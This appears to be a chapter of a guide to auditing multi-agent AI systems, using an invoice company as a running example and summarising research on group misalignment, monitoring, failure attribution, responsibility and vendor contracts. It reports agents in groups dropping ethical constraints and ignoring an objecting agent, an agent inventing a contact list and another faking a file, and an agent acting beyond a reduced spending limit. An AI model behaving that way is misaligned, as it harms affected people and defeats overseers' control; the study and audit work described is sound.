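### How every local check can pass while the whole breaks a rule

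de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, work through an example from lending. Some loan applicants have a "thin file", with few past loans from which to estimate whether they will repay. In the example they are just as creditworthy as everyone else, but the estimates for them are less certain. Each lending program subtracts a penalty for this:

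score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

λ measures how heavily the program penalises uncertainty. In the paper's simulation, λ starts at about 0.3, and the uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. If an applicant with an ordinary file and one with a thin file both have an estimate of 0.60, they score 0.51 and about 0.41 respectively. If the program approves everyone who scores at least, say, 0.50, only the applicant with the ordinary file gets a loan.

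The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision. They always do, so every program passes. But the programs can still break a rule that limits the difference in approval rates between the two groups, because the unequal treatment happens before the score is calculated. In the simulation, 200 such programs reacted to a shared signal about losses and became more cautious over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, though the limit was 5, and no program ever failed the local check.

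This is a slightly odd example of a problem with many agents, since one cautious program would also produce a gap. The simulation is designed to make the programs' caution rise, which accounts for much of the growth in the gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the example as mainly a case of shared signals and unequal measurement. It still shows that an auditor has to test a rule at the level where it applies. For the finance director's rule, the auditor would join both agents' records, list every supplier created in April, and see whether a person checked each one before its first payment.

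The paper also proposes an architecture called ARIA, which adds monitoring of the whole group of agents, limits on each agent's authority that the organisation can tighten immediately, and regular tests of whether human supervisors are still competent. Nobody has tested it in a real bank. In the lending simulation, group monitoring held the gap at 5.2 points, but the monitor had access to the true gap immediately and at no cost. In a second simulation, the median warning came 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that checked only for forbidden actions, but the researchers had designed this simulation so that harmless behaviour changed first. The three researchers, who work at the bank Santander, propose a five-stage field trial and point out that a bank evaluating its own architecture has an incentive to find that it works.

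### Groups of agents compared with single agents

The programs in those simulations followed fixed formulas. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used language models instead in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents with roles such as manager and specialist, all running on the same model.

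In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each task was based on conduct that had led a US federal agency to act against a company. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, a software team had to write a program. One program recommends news articles from a collection in which false stories attract more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

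A language model scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. The researchers scored the two programs by running them. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table gives the group's score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
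|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents scored higher on ethics than groups, partly because they refused more often and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score. For Opus 4.1's proposals, the gap was 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale, and 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored the groups lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

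With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings and was unchanged in the third. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group. All these models are old by late 2026, and the researchers designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model behaves well alone but not in a group. An organisation that has tested an agent alone therefore still has to test the group.

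The transcripts suggest how the good behaviour gets lost. A manager agent split the task into parts, and constraints it left out of a part's instructions tended to be lost. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering harm. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent that had developed a balanced way to rank articles approved another agent's plan to maximise false ones. Adding simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

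The invoice company could lose a rule in the same way. Suppose it protects a separate paying agent from manipulative emails by showing that agent only the order, the goods receipt and the amount. If the supplier's account number changed two days ago, the agent has no record of it and cannot follow an instruction to wait ten days after such a change. The payment system has to enforce the rule instead. An auditor can look for such losses by following each rule through every handover and checking that whatever takes the final action has both the rule and the facts needed to apply it.

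### The Australian framework for agents in different organisations

An auditor can't check how a rule is applied inside another company's systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, covers this limit more thoroughly than most guidance. It analyses multi-agent systems link by link, where a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a shared file. It sorts links into three tiers by the minimum governance that both agents are certain to share.

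| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | The invoice agent and the purchasing assistant | The company |
| Federated | Several organisations, by contract or through a platform | The invoice agent and a supplier's agent under a contract | Each company for its own agent, and both through the contract and any shared system |
| Open | Nobody | An agent that answers strangers' emails | The company for its own agent; the rest depends on voluntary standards |

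For each tier, the framework lists risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely, and the failures that can follow. It then lists controls that prevent a failure, limit its damage, or test whether other controls work. A further group, such as shared identities and logs, supports the rest. An assessor at the invoice company could apply it like this:

1. List every link between agents, including those that nobody planned. A process designed for human suppliers changes tier as soon as one supplier lets an agent write its emails.
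2. Assign each link to a tier.
3. Mark the risk factors that are present and the failures they could cause.
4. Choose controls for each failure, and write down who is able to carry them out.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, narrow what the agent may do or don't connect it.

The fourth step is the most useful because it identifies controls that the company wants but can't apply alone. It can also identify controls that nobody has a reason to apply. The framework cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no way to communicate with each other. They weren't language models, but the result is a warning about agents that set prices, since each deployer profits from the higher margins and its own audit may find nothing wrong.

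The framework lets the organisation choose from a selection of controls. It doesn't report any trial in which assessors used it, so it is unknown whether it helps them find more problems. Parts of it also describe arrangements that hardly exist yet. The industry representatives consulted for it rarely connected agents on purpose. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers.

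### A supplier's agent that negotiates payment dates

Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers starts using an agent that offers discounts for early payment. The company gives its invoice agent a tool for replying to suppliers, so that it can agree on payment dates. For a €4,000 invoice due on 30 May, the supplier's agent offers 2% off if the company pays by 12 May. The invoice agent accepts and sends €3,920 on 12 May, and the money arrives on 13 May.

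The company's instructions treat an invoice as paid when the transfer leaves, while the supplier's treat it as paid when the money arrives. The supplier's agent therefore cancels the discount, records €80 as overdue and puts the next delivery on hold. Each company's auditor would find that its own agent had followed its instructions. A common data format wouldn't have helped, because both agents would have entered the same date in the same field. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this difference in interpretation semantic divergence.

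The company can fill in only its own side of the map.

| Part of the map | What the company knows | What only the supplier knows |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Its agent can accept a date and release a payment | Whether a late payment stops deliveries automatically |
| Permitted actions | Its agent may accept discounts on invoices up to €5,000 | Whether the supplier's agent may grant 2% |
| Assigned tasks | Its agent pays by the agreed date | Who checks that the money has arrived |
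| Who answers | The head of accounts payable, for accepting the offer | Who can confirm or undo an offer |

The supplier has the same gaps in reverse. Neither company's column includes the meaning of "paid by", because the two must first agree on one. Their contract could define it, name a person on each side, and allow one working day in which either may withdraw. The framework also suggests that both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before they commit, which would give people something to check. The companies probably wouldn't want a slower process for an €80 discount.

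In a negotiation that lasts several days, an agent may also act on authority that has since been reduced. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. The invoice company can test for this by withdrawing the agent's authority to accept discounts after an offer has arrived and checking whether the agent still sends an acceptance.

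The company can't test the two agents together unless the supplier takes part. It could build a stand-in for the supplier's agent, but its engineer would probably give the stand-in the company's own understanding of "paid by", and the test would pass. A joint test with 20 harmless invoices, some of them paid on the last possible day, would reveal that the two agents interpret "paid by" differently.

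### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

With both logs, an investigator could explain the missing €80 in a few minutes. Longer chains are harder to investigate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a 2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, an agent running on Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. The o3 agent made the first error, but the search might have ended at once if the second agent had reported that there was no list.

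*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and step. The best method, which had a language model read the log, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

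*AgenTracer*, also from 2025, trained a small model on failures created by planting errors or by replaying runs with corrected steps. It reported results up to 18% better on Who&When than much larger general models. Newer models may do considerably better than either, but an auditor shouldn't rely on such a tool until someone has tested it on failures in the company's own logs whose cause is known. A tool with 14.2% accuracy would point her to the wrong step about six times out of seven.

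The definition is more useful to her than the tools because she can use it to decide what to change in repeated test runs. She corrects one suspicious step and sees how often the failure disappears. But the definition works poorly for the lost discount. If either agent had used the other's meaning of "paid by", the companies would have had no dispute, so both steps qualify. The definition picks out the supplier's agent only because it made the first offer. In other cases, no single correction would have helped, because the harm came from a combination of many reasonable steps.

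When a process spans two companies, the auditor also needs to match their records, so both logs have to use the same identifier for each message and their clocks have to agree. Each company can sign its own records, which commits it to its version of events but doesn't prove that version is true.

### Dividing responsibility by causal share

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to go further and calculate how much responsibility each party has for causing a harm. "Provenance" here means a record of which components and parties influenced the result, and how. A party's causal contribution is

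κ = P(harm given what happened) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

where P stands for probability. A party's share is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Whatever remains goes to an "institutional layer", the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation.

In the case of the €12,000 that the clerk paid to a thief's account after the agent had changed the bank details, an investigator might estimate that the loss was 90% likely as things stood. It would have been 30% likely if the engineer had withdrawn the tool for editing bank details, and 10% likely if the clerk had looked up the account's history. Each person's contribution is the difference their action would have made, which is 0.6 for the engineer and 0.8 for the clerk. But the clerk's screen gave her no reason to look. If the investigator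 judges that she couldn't have foreseen the loss, her share drops from the largest to zero. This judgement affects the result far more than the arithmetic does, and the investigator can't get it from a log.

The formula also fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the thief sent the same email to the invoice agent and the purchasing assistant, and each had a tool for editing bank details and used it to change the account. If either agent had lacked the tool, the other would still have made the change. The formula therefore assigns zero contribution both to the engineer's decision to give the invoice agent the tool and to the decision to give it to the assistant, although two people took the same unnecessary risk. The proposal would then assign the whole loss to the institutional layer. Its rules also don't specify how large that layer's share should be in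 ordinary cases, so two investigators with identical estimates could divide the same loss differently.

Under the proposal, anyone who contributed to a harm they could foresee gets a causal share, even if they took every sensible precaution, so having a share doesn't mean they were to blame.

Legal liability can also differ from each party's contribution to the loss. The company generally still owes the supplier €12,000, even if a fault in the vendor's software caused the entire loss. The company's contract with the vendor may limit what it can recover to, say, a year's fees. A finding that the vendor contributed 60% wouldn't by itself entitle the company to 60% of the money.

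The paper's experiments test whether failures can be predicted, not how to assign responsibility for them. On four benchmarks, monitoring programs recognised runs that were heading for failure better than chance, and better than a language model without special training. That could help a company stop an agent in time. In the example that assigns responsibility, Hu and colleagues use their own judgement to link warning signs to a tool's developer and a platform's operator, and nobody checked whether courts, auditors or the parties would agree. It is worth adopting a simpler part of the approach now, in which each party writes down before deployment what it knows about the risks and what it has undertaken to do. An investigator can then use these records to judge what was foreseeable, rather than rely on people's memories.

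### Business rules that nobody owns

The vendor supplies the purchasing assistant, but the company's staff tell it what to do. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish two boundaries. The interface boundary is where a user starts a task and software routes it. The accountability boundary is where people keep the evidence, review the result and sign for it. A company can move the interface boundary to a vendor without moving the accountability boundary.

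In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, whether the second can move depends on how hard it is to verify the output and how easily responsibility can pass to someone else. Reading the amount from an invoice is easy to check, and a vendor can guarantee a certain accuracy, so the company can buy this step as a component. Approving a payment is harder to hand over because the finance director will still ask her own staff about it, so the company could keep that step in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with several industries but don't test it on data.

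Their most useful idea for an auditor is "rule debt". Companies used to keep many of their rules in approval workflows and permission settings, which had owners and histories. With an agent, an employee can create a rule by typing a sentence. A purchasing analyst might tell the assistant, "Treat any supplier that a department head recommends as approved", even though the official policy still requires two quotes. The new rule has no owner, version history or tests, and the vendor regards it as the customer's text. The company is responsible for every supplier added under the rule, perhaps long after the analyst has left.

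To find such rules, the auditor can export all standing instructions, saved preferences and templates from each agent, including those individual employees wrote. She marks every sentence that sets a rule about money, access or people, and compares it with the official policy. Someone then has to take responsibility for each marked rule or delete it. An instruction such as "write politely" can stay as it is.

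### Contract terms for logs, changes and audits

The auditor may be unable to do much of this for a purchased agent unless the contract gives the company the right to do it. The periods below are examples.

| Subject | What the company should secure | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every tool call, rejected call and approval in its own cases, in a format it can search, including after the contract ends | The auditor sees results but not how they came about |
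| Instructions | Export of everything its staff have entered, and a description of the vendor's built-in rules | Unowned rules stay hidden |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or built-in instruction, and use of the old version during tests | Earlier tests stop applying without anyone noticing |
| Audit | Access for its internal and external auditors and any regulator | The company depends on the vendor's own assurances |
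| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, and a halt to the deletion of relevant logs | The evidence expires before the investigation begins |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology provider supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. The invoice company isn't a financial firm, but it can use the Act's wording as a starting point.

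Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. An urgent security fix can't wait 30 days, so the contract can allow immediate changes with notice afterwards. A vendor with thousands of customers on one system may refuse individual inspections, partly to protect the other customers' data. A recent report from an independent auditor can replace those inspections if it covers this agent and not just the vendor's data centre. The vendor may also use another company's language model, and it can't warn the buyer about model changes it isn't told about. The buyer should ask what notice the vendor is entitled to under its contract with that company.

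A contractual right to records may be slow to exercise or useless in practice. Before signing or renewing, the company can pick one supplier entry the assistant created last month and ask the vendor for the complete record. If the answer takes six weeks or leaves out the instruction the assistant was following, the company can still negotiate.
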